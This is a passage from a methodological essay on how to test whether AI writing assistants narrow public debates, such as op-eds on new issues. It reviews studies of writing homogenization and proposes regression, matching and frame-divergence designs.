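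### Choosing the dates

The obvious date for T is 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, but assistants could affect some kinds of writing only later. *The Digital Divide in Generative AI* (Lee, Borchers and colleagues, 2026), a study of applications to a selective US university, counts essays due on 1 January 2023 as written before ChatGPT, because applicants had had only a month to use it and many were still on a waiting list. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) studies papers from CHI, the largest conference on human–computer interaction. Authors could first have used the new tools for papers submitted in September 2023, for the 2024 conference.

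Op-eds take less time to publish, but newspaper contributors took up assistants slowly. In 2025, AI-written text was still rare on the opinion pages of the national US papers. Any effect on these pages would therefore show up mostly as a change in trend (δ), not as a jump in December 2022 (γ). A change in trend is harder to attribute to assistants because many other things also change gradually.

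Gradual change is easy to miss from one year to the next. Kosch and colleagues compared how often papers at one conference used common grammatical words such as "of" and "the". Nearly all the year-to-year changes since 2021 were among the smallest in the conference's history, but the change from 2016 to 2026 was larger than in any other ten-year span.

Some researchers replace post_t with an index of exposure that rises with each new model. The original Reddit study used an index of seven model releases. Liu made 1,000 indices with the same steps on random dates, and 22% of them fitted the corrected scores at least as well as the original. Any index that only rises will resemble many other gradual trends, so it needs to fit better than nearly all randomly dated indices.

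The start of the series matters too, as the corrected Reddit results showed. An early start includes years when the debate may have been quite different, while a late start leaves too few months to estimate a trend. Researchers should choose the start before seeing the results and report at least one alternative.

### Testing arbitrary cutoff dates

A researcher can check whether late 2022 was unusual by running the same regression with each of the other months as T. If 25 of 60 possible cutoffs give a drop at least as large as the one in December 2022, that drop is unremarkable. The shift on Reddit was similarly unremarkable.

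For this test, it is safer to take the arbitrary cutoff dates from before 2022 and to leave later data out of those regressions. If assistants did have an effect, cutoffs in 2023 would pick up much of the same change and make the true date look less unusual than it is. Neighbouring cutoffs also give nearly the same estimate, so 60 of them provide much less information than 60 separate events would.

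Kosch and colleagues had enough earlier papers to make a stronger comparison. They measured how much papers changed between 2021–23 and 2024–26, then ranked this change against 37 earlier changes between neighbouring three-year periods. Twelve of the fourteen measures they list, including word length and vocabulary variety, had never changed as much before. They also trained a classifier to distinguish 2024–26 papers from 2021–23 papers using only grammatical words. It scored 0.864, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.581 for an arbitrary split at 2014.

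### Why old issues are a poor guide to new ones

An interrupted time series needs several years of data from before 2022, so it can only follow issues that were already old when ChatGPT appeared, such as gun control. Most people who write about gun control know the usual arguments and don't need an assistant to list them, but someone writing about a question that arose last week has much less to draw on. A study of gun control could therefore find no effect even if new debates were narrowing quickly.

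### Comparing issues at the same age

To study new issues, a researcher needs many of them from each period:

1. Choose a fixed set of newspapers and a threshold of attention. For example, an issue's age might start in the first month when it is the subject of 0.5% of their opinion pieces, provided it had stayed below 0.1% for the previous three years.
2. List every issue that crossed the threshold in 2012–2019 and in 2023–2026.
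3. Match each recent issue with an older one on topic area, volume of coverage and partisanship.
4. Code the same number of texts for each issue in each month of its age, and calculate entropy with a correction for sample size.
5. Compare how entropy changes with age in the two groups.

The threshold should be a share of all opinion pieces, because newspapers don't print the same number every year. If the chosen papers printed 3,000 opinion pieces a month in 2014 and 2,000 in 2025, a threshold of 0.5% would be 15 pieces a month in 2014 and 10 in 2025. Requiring three quiet years excludes old issues that have returned to the news. Any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, so the researcher should repeat the analysis with a higher and a lower one.

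The comparison in the last step is another regression:

H_ia = α_i + β·a + δ·a·recent_i + ε_ia

H_ia is the entropy of issue i when it is a months old, and α_i is that issue's starting level. The variable recent_i is 1 for issues from 2023–2026 and 0 for older ones. β is the monthly change in entropy among older issues, which estimates ordinary consolidation, and δ is the additional monthly change among recent ones.

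Suppose β is −0.020 nats a month and δ is −0.015. After a year, entropy has fallen by 0.24 nats in the older debates and 0.42 in the recent ones, so the effective number of frames has fallen by 21% and 34% respectively. Percentages are easier to compare across issues than counts of frames, which depend on the codebook.

A straight line may fit badly because some debates widen at first, as the one over plant biotechnology did. So the researcher should also compare the groups when the debates are particular ages, such as one, three, six and twelve months.

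The regression also misses any narrowing that happens before the first measurement. If assistants gave every contributor the same three arguments from the first day, a debate might start narrow and stay narrow. Its slope would be zero, and α_i would absorb the low starting level. To detect this, the researcher also has to compare starting levels, using the same general codebook for every issue.

### Choosing issues by rule

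A debate from 2014 is easy to recall if it ended with one memorable frame, while debates from last year are easy to recall however they turned out. Listing from memory twenty debates from the 2010s and twenty from recent years would be much quicker, but the two lists would be selected differently.

Suppose half of all debates narrow by 40% in their first year and the other half by 10%, both before and after 2022. The true average is 25% in both periods. If a researcher recalls only the sharply narrowing debates from the 2010s but both kinds from recent years, the average will be 40% for the 2010s and 25% for recent years. Debates will then seem to narrow less since assistants arrived, although nothing has changed. Asking an assistant for a list of debates wouldn't help much, since its training data presumably also covers famous debates more fully.

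A rule also prevents researchers from choosing issues that suit their hypothesis. A program can search the newspapers for names and phrases that suddenly become common, and coders can then decide which of these concern a question people disagree about. The coders should see only texts from the first month, so they can't favour debates that later narrowed. Issues that soon faded should stay on the list. If a debate has too few texts to measure after three months, researchers can still use the first three months and report how many debates ended early in each period.

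### Matching the issues

Topic area, volume and partisanship all matter when comparing debates from before and after 2022. Scientists and regulators may dominate the start of a technical debate, while a moral dispute draws in other people. More writers can produce more arguments, and in a partisan debate, writers may adopt their party's arguments early. A researcher could measure partisanship by how far left-leaning and right-leaning newspapers differ in the positions they print.

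The measures used to match debates should all come from each debate's first month. If assistants make op-eds easier to write, they may increase the number of texts later on. Matching on a whole year's volume would then pair a recent debate with an older one that drew more interest without assistants, which could distort the estimated effect.

Researchers cannot match a few dozen issues closely on every characteristic. Liu used fourteen characteristics to match 25 groups of right-wing users with the most similar of 31 left-wing groups. The matched groups were less alike than the unmatched ones on nine of these characteristics. Researchers should therefore match on only a few characteristics and check that matching has made the groups more similar.

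Many issues from 2023–2026 concern AI itself, so no issue from the 2010s matches them exactly. An earlier dispute over a new technology, such as e-cigarettes, is probably the best match. People who write about AI may also use assistants more than other writers. Researchers should report results with and without AI issues, because an effect that appears only in debates about AI might come from the subject rather than from the assistants.

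### The pandemic years

The list leaves out 2020–2022 because the pandemic makes issues from those years hard to compare with others. The pandemic took up so much of the news that another issue might not have reached the threshold, or might have lost attention within days of reaching it. Many of the new issues were also about the pandemic, and people debated them under unusual conditions.

To follow each older debate for twelve months before the pandemic, the researcher has to leave out these starting dates and also use only issues that crossed the threshold by about February 2019. An issue that crossed it in June 2019 was only nine months old when the pandemic began in March 2020. Debates that began in 2022 can span the release of ChatGPT. Mpox, for example, became a public issue in the US around May 2022, about six months before ChatGPT appeared.

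The same limit applies to the most recent issues. By December 2026, only issues that had crossed the threshold by December 2025 were at least a year old. The debate over AI-written op-eds, which began in August, was four months old.

The pandemic years are still useful as a separate group. Suppose entropy falls by 0.02 nats a month in debates from 2012–2019, by 0.035 in those from 2020–2022 and by 0.05 in those from 2023–2026. Comparing only the first and last periods would suggest that assistants had a large effect. Including the middle group would show that consolidation had already sped up before most people had an assistant, provided the researcher used only months before December 2022.

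### What else changed

A difference between the periods could also come from changes in how people publish or how researchers collect texts.

| Change | How it could look like narrowing | What a researcher can do |
|---|---|---|
| Access to platform data | The recent sample contains only popular posts, or only those that an outside archive saved | Collect both periods in the same way, or use newspapers |
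| Moderation | A platform removes posts with certain positions | Analyse platforms with different rules separately |
| Paywalls | The recent sample has fewer original pieces and more free, reprinted ones | Get the full text of the same newspapers for both periods |
| Who posts | New contributors resemble one another more than the old ones did | Follow a fixed panel of authors |
| Text length | Shorter texts contain fewer frames each | Compare texts of equal length and run a length placebo |
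| Speed of news | A recent debate has gone further after a month than an older one had | Measure age by number of texts as well as by months |

Some of these changes happened close to ChatGPT's release. Elon Musk bought Twitter about a month before it and soon changed the platform's moderation. Twitter ended free access to its data a few months later. The effects of these events would be almost impossible to separate from those of assistants in an interrupted time series of tweets.

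The speed of news most directly affects comparisons of debates at the same age. Suppose a debate took 300 op-eds to settle on its main frames in both 2014 and 2025, but newspapers printed them over six months in 2014 and two months in 2025. At two months old, the 2025 debate would look much narrower, but the difference would disappear if the researcher compared each debate after its first 300 op-eds. A narrowing is more convincing if it appears at the same number of op-eds as well as at the same number of months.

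Boilerplate text can create a trend that doesn't reflect any change in the debate. Kosch and colleagues counted phrases that different papers shared and found that some of the most common came from the publisher's copyright notice. The notice was in 20 of the 25 papers they sampled from 2020, but in only 6% of the papers from 2019. News websites add similar text, such as invitations to subscribe, so researchers should remove it before comparing articles.

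### Following the same outlets and authors

A fixed panel of newspapers prevents the mix of outlets from changing between periods, though their owners and editorial rules can still change. A fixed panel of authors goes further, because the researcher can compare each person's writing with the same person's earlier work. Doshi and Li, in *Writing in Symbiosis*, did this with 2,100 people who posted on public servers of the chat platform Discord both before and after ChatGPT's release. Their regression is:

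y_it = α_i + β·post_t + γ·length_it + δ_c + ε_it

Here y_it is a feature of author i's writing at time t, such as average sentence length. α_i is the author's usual level, β the change after ChatGPT, γ the effect of text length, and δ_c the usual level for that type of server. The topics were also balanced across the two periods.

The authors didn't all change in the same direction, which an average would have hidden. About 18% came to write more like recent language models, 21% kept an older style or moved further towards it, 41% changed moderately, and the rest fitted no group. β also includes everything else that changed after 2022, and Doshi and Li measured style and how often people mentioned AI, not what they argued.

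A panel also leaves out newcomers, who may write much of the debate. In r/AskConservatives, people who first posted after December 2022 wrote 73% of the later comments, and Liu found that comments by newcomers on the right were slightly more alike than those by long-standing members. A forum can therefore become more uniform even if none of its old members change. Researchers should report results for the panel alongside those for all authors, since the gap shows how much of the change could come from changes in who is writing.

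Newspapers' veteran columnists are the easiest op-ed writers to follow over many years, but almost none of them published AI-written text in 2025. Guest contributors used assistants far more, but few write often enough to include in a panel. A study of columnists could still detect arguments they had picked up from assistants and put in their own words, but it would miss most of the op-eds that assistants drafted.

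### Studies of public writing so far

Several large studies have compared public writing from before and after ChatGPT's release. *Testing English News Articles for Lexical Homogenization* (Fitterer, Gangl and Ulbrich, 2025) compared news from 2018 and 2024. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, used seven datasets but compared periods in only three: stories posted on Reddit, local news from the site Patch, and abstracts of computer science preprints. The table also includes the studies of CHI papers and university applications.

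| Study | Texts | What it measured | How it handled length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitterer and colleagues | 62,067 news articles, 2018 and 2024 | Words | Measures designed to depend little on length | No clear narrowing |
| Sourati and colleagues | 778,311 stories, articles and abstracts, 2018–2024 | Style | A 200-word minimum, for stories only | Less variation in style |
| Moon and colleagues | Personal statements by 372,793 applicants | Words and ideas | No correction that Liu and Shu could verify | More varied words, more similar ideas |
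| Lee and colleagues | 81,663 applications, 2020–2024 | Words | Some measures designed to depend little on length | Surface features converged |
| Kosch and colleagues | 14,262 CHI papers, 1982–2026 | Words and style | Extracts of equal length, and comparisons within length groups | More varied words, and a small, temporary rise in shared phrases |

### Wider vocabulary in news and research papers

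Fitterer and colleagues drew a random sample of online news from 20 English-speaking countries and calculated three measures of vocabulary. MTLD, the average number of words a text runs before its vocabulary becomes repetitive, rose from 214 to 255, a rise about eight times the difference between two random halves of the same year's articles. The other two measures hardly changed, so Fitterer and colleagues concluded there was no clear effect on the variety of words. Words that language models use unusually often rose from 0.23% to 0.35% of the total.

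Comparing random halves of one year shows how much results vary by chance, but not how much vocabulary normally changes between years. With only 2018 and 2024 to compare, Fitterer and colleagues couldn't tell an effect of assistants from a trend that began in 2019. They left out some 2024 articles so that both years had the same total word count, but the average article was still 13% longer in 2024. This probably matters little, because their measures depend only weakly on length.

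In CHI papers, MTLD rose by 19% between 2021–23 and 2024–26, almost the same as the rise in news. Kosch and colleagues calculated MTLD from the first 1,500 words of each paper and got a similar result from the full texts. They also found the same increase in word length among short and long papers.

These results don't show that writers had become less alike, because MTLD measures the variety of words within a single text. If every op-ed used the same 400 words, each would have a rich vocabulary even though the whole debate used only 400 words.

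Kosch and colleagues therefore also measured similarity between papers. They took 25 papers from each year, cut each to 2,000 words and calculated the share of four-word phrases that appeared in at least two papers. This share averaged 0.39% from 2009 to 2020, was between 0.42% and 0.45% from 2021 to 2025, and returned to 0.39% in 2026. If assistants had caused the rise, it should have started in 2024 and probably continued into 2026.

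Vocabulary in CHI papers also began to change before their authors could have used ChatGPT. The best-fitting break was 2021 for the share of long words and 2022 for average word length. Kosch and colleagues conclude that language models accelerated a change that had already started. But the conference nearly tripled in size over this period, many of its authors were new, and more of its papers were about AI. It also replaced its page limit with a word limit in 2021, the year of the break in long words. Kosch and colleagues didn't follow individual authors, so these changes may explain some of the acceleration.

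### Less variation in style

Sourati and colleagues measured how much texts from the same month differ in complexity. They scored each text on five features, including the entropy of its words and the average distance between grammatically linked words, and calculated the variance of the scores. In their interrupted time series, the trend in variance shifted downwards in all three datasets after ChatGPT's release. Variance among preprint abstracts had already been falling, and the decline became almost three times as steep. Variance on Patch had been rising slightly before it began to fall, and the Reddit stories had shown no significant trend before the release. Only Patch showed a significant immediate drop, and the Patch data end in November 2023.

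They also tested whether the share of AI-written text in earlier months helped predict the variance. It did for abstracts and Reddit stories but not for Patch. The Reddit result is weak evidence because the test used data from the previous 20 months for each prediction and estimated about 40 coefficients from about 60 months of data.

Text length is a larger concern. Several of the five features depend on it, so if stories become more alike in length, their scores also become more alike. Liu found this in the Reddit political comments. The spread of word entropy fell after 2022, but it followed the spread of comment lengths almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.98 for right-wing users. Once Liu removed the effect of length, the fall disappeared. Length may also explain some of the decline that Sourati and colleagues found, and a length placebo could show how much.

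Their experiment gives better evidence that assistants can make style more uniform. They took 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT and had three language models rephrase them or correct their grammar. The variance fell in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, instruction and type of text that they highlight. Changes in who was writing or what they wrote about can't explain the fall, because the original and rewritten texts had the same authors and subjects.

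The rewriting mostly preserved meaning. Four members of the team compared 20 pairs of texts and rated their similarity of content at 2.97 out of 3 on average. So people who only ask an assistant to polish an op-ed may end up with a more standard style but the same argument. The experiment didn't cover people who ask an assistant what to argue.

### More similar ideas in admissions essays

Only Moon and colleagues' study of admissions essays measured ideas directly. An early version, *Impersonal Statements*, covered over 160,000 essays, and a later one, *LLM-Era College Admissions Essays Exhibit Paradoxical Semantic Trends*, extended the study to 372,793 applicants at four US universities. After ChatGPT's release, essays used more varied words, so a study of vocabulary alone would have found only a widening. But the essays also became closer in meaning to one another, as did the sentences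 within each essay.

*Impersonal Statements* reports checks that ruled out earlier trends and effects of the pandemic. Three controlled experiments by Moon and colleagues also suggest that assistants played a role, since using AI produced the same combination of varied words and similar ideas. The size of the change in real essays is less certain, because shifts in average length can affect measured similarity. Application rules often limit length (the essays that Lee and colleagues studied had to be 250 to 650 words), but the average can still shift within those limits.

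Admissions also changed for other reasons. Lee and colleagues compared admission rates for applicants with and without fee waivers, which they used as a sign of low income. The gap had already shifted in 2022, probably because universities had made test scores optional during the pandemic. In June 2023, the Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions but allowed universities to consider what applicants write about how race has affected their lives. More applicants may then have written about this, which could explain part of the convergence, especially since Moon and colleagues found the strongest changes among minority applicants.

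### The missing study of arguments

No published study appears to have coded the arguments people made about new issues before and after 2022. Kim and colleagues come closest, but they compared people with models rather than comparing debates from different periods.

Their figures allow a rough comparison. In the six recent *Boston Review* forums, the unique rate of the human writers' main arguments was 84.0%, compared with 78.6% across all the magazine's forums, so the recent forums show no sign of narrowing. But there are only six, the questions differ, and editors choose the contributors, so this is very weak evidence about debates that anyone can join.

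## Tracing a narrowing to assistants

If debates from 2023–2026 narrow faster as they age than debates from 2012–2019 did, assistants could be the cause, but so could anything else that changed between the two periods. If assistants are the cause, texts should become more alike where people have easier access to assistants or use them more. Giving some writers an assistant should produce the same effect in experiments. Debates should also move towards the frames that assistants suggest.

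### A ten-week head start on Change.org

The best evidence on access comes from Change.org, a website where anyone can start a petition. In 2023 the company added an OpenAI-based tool that turns a short description of a cause into a full draft. Users in the United States, Britain and Canada got the tool in October, and users in Australia got it ten weeks later because of internal logistics. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) used this delay as a natural experiment in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*. They collected 1.5 million petitions from 2022 to 2024 and based their main analysis on 277,496 English-language petitions from the four countries.

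Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in Australia from the change in the other three countries. If similarity rose by 0.06 where people had the tool and by 0.01 in Australia, the estimated effect would be 0.05. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that influenced all four countries equally, such as a better version of ChatGPT. The method assumes that, without the tool, similarity would have changed by the same amount in Australia as in the other three countries.

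The outcome was the mean pairwise similarity of the petitions' embeddings, calculated for each country and week. Access to the tool raised this similarity by 0.055 (95% interval 0.051 to 0.059), or 9% of the earlier average of 0.583.

Many people used the tool. By mid-December, a classifier flagged 58% of petitions in the three countries as AI-written, compared with 18% in Australia, where people could still use ChatGPT. The study therefore measures the effect of giving a convenient tool to people who already had assistants, which is probably smaller than the effect of having assistants at all.

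The timing also suggests that the tool was the cause. The share of petition titles containing the word "implement" rose from under 1% to 4–5% around October in the three countries and around December in Australia.

### Longer petitions and unrelated causes

Access to the tool also made petitions about 55 words longer, and the median petition before the launch had 110 words. Liu and Shu showed on Reddit that longer texts can look more alike even when their content is unrelated. Corpus and colleagues did not adjust similarity for length, and they used an encoder that Liu and Shu didn't test, so the size and even the direction of the error are unknown. The starting similarity of 0.583 is a warning sign because it is high for petitions on topics from pop culture to policing.

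One of their checks gives a partial answer. Among 139,084 petitions on government and public safety, the tool had no significant effect on length but still made vocabulary more varied and sentences more complex. Length therefore can't explain every change in the texts. But they didn't recalculate similarity for these petitions, which would have been the most useful test. Anyone with the texts could still run that test or a length placebo.

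Other checks make it unlikely that the subjects or writers changed much. The mix of topics barely changed, and the number of people starting petitions stayed close to a forecast from earlier years. One remaining weakness is that the similarity analysis used only Australia for comparison. Australia held a referendum on an Indigenous Voice to Parliament two weeks after the launch. If many Australian petitions that month were about the referendum, they would have looked more alike, and the study would have underestimated the tool's effect.

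Even if the rise in similarity is real, it probably reflects style more than arguments. Most pairs of petitions in a given week concern unrelated causes, such as saving a library and bringing back a television show. Such petitions share few arguments, so if they become more alike, it is probably in wording and layout. To study narrowing, a researcher would have to compare petitions for the same cause and code the reasons they give.

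### Similarity and the share of AI text on the web

Another approach is to check whether texts become more alike as AI-written text becomes more common. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled newly published websites from the Internet Archive for 33 months between August 2022 and May 2025. By the end, a detector classified about 35% of them as AI-generated or AI-assisted. Websites were more alike in months with more AI text (correlation 0.47, p = 0.004).

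They also measured how similar the texts were in style, using the three-letter sequences they shared. This similarity correlated only weakly with the share of AI text (0.24), and the correlation was not statistically significant. Yet 83% of the US adults they surveyed leaned towards agreeing that AI is making individual writing styles disappear.

The correlation of 0.47 is weak evidence because two series that both rise over time will correlate whatever the cause. The share of AI text rose through most of the period, so it closely tracked the date. If the web had gained more online shops every month, and shops' websites resemble one another, similarity would have risen with the share of AI text even if people had written all the shops' pages.

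The p-value doesn't solve this problem, because it is valid only if the months are independent. When two unrelated series each drift at random, their correlation has a standard deviation of about 0.5, so a correlation of 0.47 would be unremarkable.

Dolezal and colleagues report only the correlation between the share of AI text and the similarity of websites. A better test would compare changes from one month to the next. If AI text makes websites more alike, similarity should rise most in the months when the share of AI text rises most. Researchers could also compare parts of the web where AI text spread at different speeds.

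They also compared the websites directly. Those with AI text had an average similarity of 0.0701 to one another, a third higher than the 0.0526 among those without. But the two groups may contain different kinds of website. For example, small businesses have taken up AI text quickly, and their websites may already have been alike before they did.

This difference would also have only a small effect on the web as a whole. Suppose AI websites resemble human-written ones as much as human-written ones resemble each other. With AI text on 35% of websites, only 12% of pairs (0.35²) consist of two AI websites. The average similarity across all pairs would rise from 0.0526 to 0.0547, or by 4%.

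### Chat messages after new GPT versions

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) studied what people write to assistants. They suspected a feedback loop in which models learn beliefs from people, repeat them back, and learn them again from what those people write. Each user treats the model's view as independent evidence, although it already contains the user's own view.

In their mathematical model, one assistant talks to N − 1 people, who don't talk to each other. The assistant gives each person's belief a weight λ₁, and each person gives the assistant's belief a weight λ₂, where 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. The group becomes locked into a false belief if

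(N − 1) · λ₁ · λ₂ > 1

With 100 people, both weights need only be slightly above 0.1. The result shows that such a loop is possible, but it depends on people never discounting what they hear twice or checking it with each other.

To look for the loop in real use, they analysed 837,989 conversations from WildChat, a dataset collected through a website that gave people access to ChatGPT. They extracted the concepts in users' messages and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on neighbouring branches. Their measure of diversity is high when two randomly chosen concepts tend to lie on distant branches. They focused mainly on the 2.5% of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion.

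Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5. Qiu and colleagues then tested whether the trend bent when the website switched to a newer version of a model. Most other influences change gradually, so a sudden bend would suggest that the new version caused it. On their main measure, the trend bent downwards at all three switches they could test.

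Qiu and colleagues also followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for who was writing. All six measures then pointed to lower diversity after new versions, but the change was statistically significant for only two, and not for the main one (p = 0.07). They call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why diversity dropped.

A new version can change what people use an assistant for. If it handles long documents better, more people may paste in contracts and fewer may ask about religion, even if nobody's beliefs have changed. Three dates are also too few to rule out coincidence.

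Chat messages also differ from public debate because most are requests, such as "write an essay on abortion", which name a subject without giving a position or a reason. A person may also ask an assistant for the usual arguments and then publish a different one. The diversity of concepts in these messages therefore reflects what people want help with, and is weak evidence of the range of arguments that reach other people.

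### Experiments with essay writers

Experiments avoid most of these problems because the researcher decides who gets an assistant. Padmakumar and He ran an early one for *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* in 2023. They hired 38 writers, who produced 300 essays of roughly 300 words on topics such as the most important things students learn at school. In each session, a writer wrote one essay alone, one with GPT-3 and one with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on people's judgments of its answers. When using a model, the writer could press a key to get five suggested continuations, then accept, edit or ignore them.

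Writers accepted about 70% of the suggestions they requested, and the models wrote about a third of each essay. Padmakumar and He then used a language model to summarise every essay as a list of key points and measured how much the lists overlapped.

| Condition | Average similarity of key points | Share of key points that were unique |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.154 | 79% |
| GPT-3 | 0.158 | 78% |
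| InstructGPT | 0.166 | 74% |

The share of unique key points depends on how similar two points must be to count as the same, but essays written with InstructGPT had the lowest share at all four thresholds tested. Only the InstructGPT results differed significantly from those for writing alone. Essays written with InstructGPT were 8% more alike than essays written alone, a small effect given how much text the model supplied. The similarity score counts shared sequences of words, so some of the increase may come from phrasing rather than ideas.

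The increase came from the text that InstructGPT supplied. The parts that people typed themselves were as varied as before, so there was no sign that they had absorbed the assistant's ideas, though they had only about 15 minutes per essay to do so.

Today's assistants can write the whole essay, and Kim and colleagues found that by default they repeat one another's main arguments far more than people do. Later studies of argumentative writing have used newer models. In a user study for *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), people who relied heavily on a model cited statistics and expert opinion more often than people who wrote without one, who argued more from personal experience. Heavy users may have differed from the others to begin with. But if the model caused the difference, assistants could make arguments from personal experience rarer, and those are probably the arguments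 that vary most from person to person.

The essay experiment in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) compares people who write with no model, one model or two different models. This design can test whether essays become alike only because everyone consults the same assistant.

In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini revise 1,375 student essays on car-free cities and the US Electoral College, each in three ways. GPT-5 then scored every version from 1 to 5 on several features, and the researchers compared how much the scores varied.

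| Feature | "Please improve this essay" | Strengthen the argument and add counterarguments | "Rewrite in your own way" |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well the paragraphs connect | −78% | −68% | −69% |
| Depth of argument | −47% | +89% | −52% |
| Number of viewpoints and how well the essay combines them | +30% | +4% | +46% |

The figures are changes in variance from the original essays, so negative values mean the essays became more alike on that feature. The effect depended strongly on the instruction, which suggests that the harm from assistants depends partly on what people ask them to do.

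However, the variance of a score is a poor measure of the range of arguments. Suppose half the revised essays on the Electoral College mention one counterargument and the other half mention the same one plus a second. Their scores for viewpoints will vary, but together they contain only two counterarguments. When Inoshita and colleagues asked the model for counterarguments, the average score for viewpoints more than doubled, from 1.6 to 3.4. The essays therefore considered more sides on average, but they may all have considered the same ones. Also, no students used the tool, and they might have rejected some of its changes.

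### A meta-analysis of 19 studies

*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies that compared people working with and without generative AI. People who used AI produced work that was more alike than the work of people who didn't. The average effect was small but significant. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives it as 0.334 standard deviations, which means the average AI-assisted work resembles the others in its group more than about 63% of unaided works do. Publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results, did not explain the effect.

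The effect was strongest when people had to find ideas for a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport, and weaker in open-ended tasks, such as listing uses for a paperclip (Dolan, 2026, *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*). Writing an op-ed on a new issue is probably closer to the transport task, because the writer needs reasons relevant to one question. But the studies covered creative work, including fiction and visual art, so their average effect may not apply to public debate.

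In some of the studies, people also did a new task after they had stopped using AI, and their work was still more alike than that of people who had never used it. This is the best experimental evidence so far that people absorb ideas from assistants and don't just paste in their text, but it comes from only a few studies, and de Rooij and Biskjaer treat it as preliminary. De Rooij and Biskjaer also found a small effect in real-world comparisons, such as essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common, but other changes over the same years could explain it.

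Many of the 19 studies measured similarity with embeddings, so text length could have affected some of their results. Liu and Shu checked a well-known study of this kind, Doshi and Hauser's story experiment, for the effect of length and found that its result held.

An experiment on a new issue could separate the two ways assistants might narrow a debate. The researcher would randomly assign people to write an op-ed alone, to write it with an assistant, or to read an assistant's list of arguments and then write alone. A month later, everyone would list as many reasons as they could without help. If the third group's op-eds repeated the listed arguments, people had picked them up from the assistant, and the later lists would show whether they still remembered them.

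Even this experiment would leave out how people in a real debate respond to each other. They read and copy each other, which could spread an assistant's argument well beyond its users. But editors may reject op-eds that repeat the same point, which would limit the effect.

### Testing whether a debate moves towards assistants' frames

If assistants shape a debate, it should move towards the frames they suggest. A researcher can test this by asking assistants about the issue:

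1. When the issue appears, ask the assistants that people are using at the time about it, in many everyday wordings, and save the answers.
2. Repeat this every month, both with and without web search.
3. Mix the answers with the published texts and have coders assign frames to all of them, using one codebook and without knowing which is which.
4. Calculate the share of each frame in the assistants' answers, giving more weight to assistants with more users.
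5. Measure how far the debate's shares lie from the assistants' shares in each month.

For the last step, the researcher can use the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P is the debate's set of shares, A is the assistants' set, and H is entropy, then

JSD(P, A) = H((P + A)/2) − (H(P) + H(A))/2

The divergence between the two sets of shares is the entropy of their frame-by-frame average minus the average of their separate entropies. It is 0 when the sets are identical and ln 2 (about 0.69) when they have no frame in common. The divergence falls as a debate moves towards the assistants' frames.

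Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, show how to measure which solutions models tend to suggest for an issue. They asked 29 models for the best solution to climate change, using 64 wordings and asking each model 50 times per wording. They sorted the solutions in the 92,800 answers into 48 topics and compared models before and after the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The odds of mentioning renewable energy were about 45 times as high for large models with this training as for smaller models without it. The large trained models were also much less likely to mention political and social approaches or alternative economic systems. On poverty and homelessness, training shifted answers towards universal basic income and retraining workers, and away from reforms to renting and pensions.

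Assistants therefore lean in particular directions, and a researcher can write these down in advance. But the direction can differ between models. Training made open models less likely to mention nuclear energy, while the commercial models that Peter and colleagues tested mentioned it much more often. A researcher who used the wrong model could conclude that a debate had moved away from assistants' leanings when it had moved towards those of the assistants people were using.

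The answers also have to come from the time of the debate. A model released a year later may have been trained on the debate, so the frames it uses most could be a result of it. That also makes the test hard to try out on older issues. An assistant asked today about e-cigarettes may give the frames that came to dominate the debate after 2013, which would make that debate seem to have moved towards assistants that didn't exist at the time.

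Web search raises a similar problem. With search on, the answers are closer to what people see, but they draw on articles from the same debate. If a frame becomes popular with columnists in October, assistants may start to suggest it in November. The researcher should therefore check whether the debate in one month moves towards the assistants' answers from the month before. Answers without search can't have come from the debate if the model's training data ended before the issue arose.

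### How assistants can shift a debate without lowering entropy

The direction test can reveal an influence that entropy misses. For example, the debate over AI-written op-eds might have five frames, with shares of 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10 among texts written by people. If assistants write a fifth of all the texts and strongly prefer the most common frame, with shares of 0.75, 0.15, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 among their texts, the first frame's overall share becomes 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.39. The others become 0.23, 0.17, 0.126 and 0.084.

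Entropy falls from 1.54 to 1.48 nats, so the debate has narrowed a little. But if the assistants' preferences are reversed, so that the frame people use least gets 0.75, the frames' shares of the debate become 0.244, 0.206, 0.17, 0.15 and 0.23. Entropy then rises to 1.59 nats, because the assistants have made a rare frame more common and the shares are more even.

| | Entropy, in nats | Effective number of frames | Divergence from the assistants' frames |
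|---|---|---|---|
| People's texts, assistants prefer the commonest frame | 1.54 | 4.7 | 0.117 |
| After assistants write a fifth of the texts | 1.48 | 4.4 | 0.077 |
| People's texts, assistants prefer the rarest frame | 1.54 | 4.7 | 0.288 |
| After assistants write a fifth of the texts | 1.59 | 4.9 | 0.183 |

Assistants write the same share of the texts in both cases, and the divergence falls by about a third in each. A researcher who looked only at entropy would report a slight narrowing in one case and a slight widening in the other. If issues were split evenly between the two kinds, the average change in entropy would be close to zero, and assistants would seem to have no effect.

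This kind of widening may not last. If the assistants' share of texts kept growing, the frame they use most would eventually dominate and entropy would fall. With these numbers, entropy would drop below its original level once assistants wrote about 40% of the texts.

### Separating assistants from ordinary consolidation

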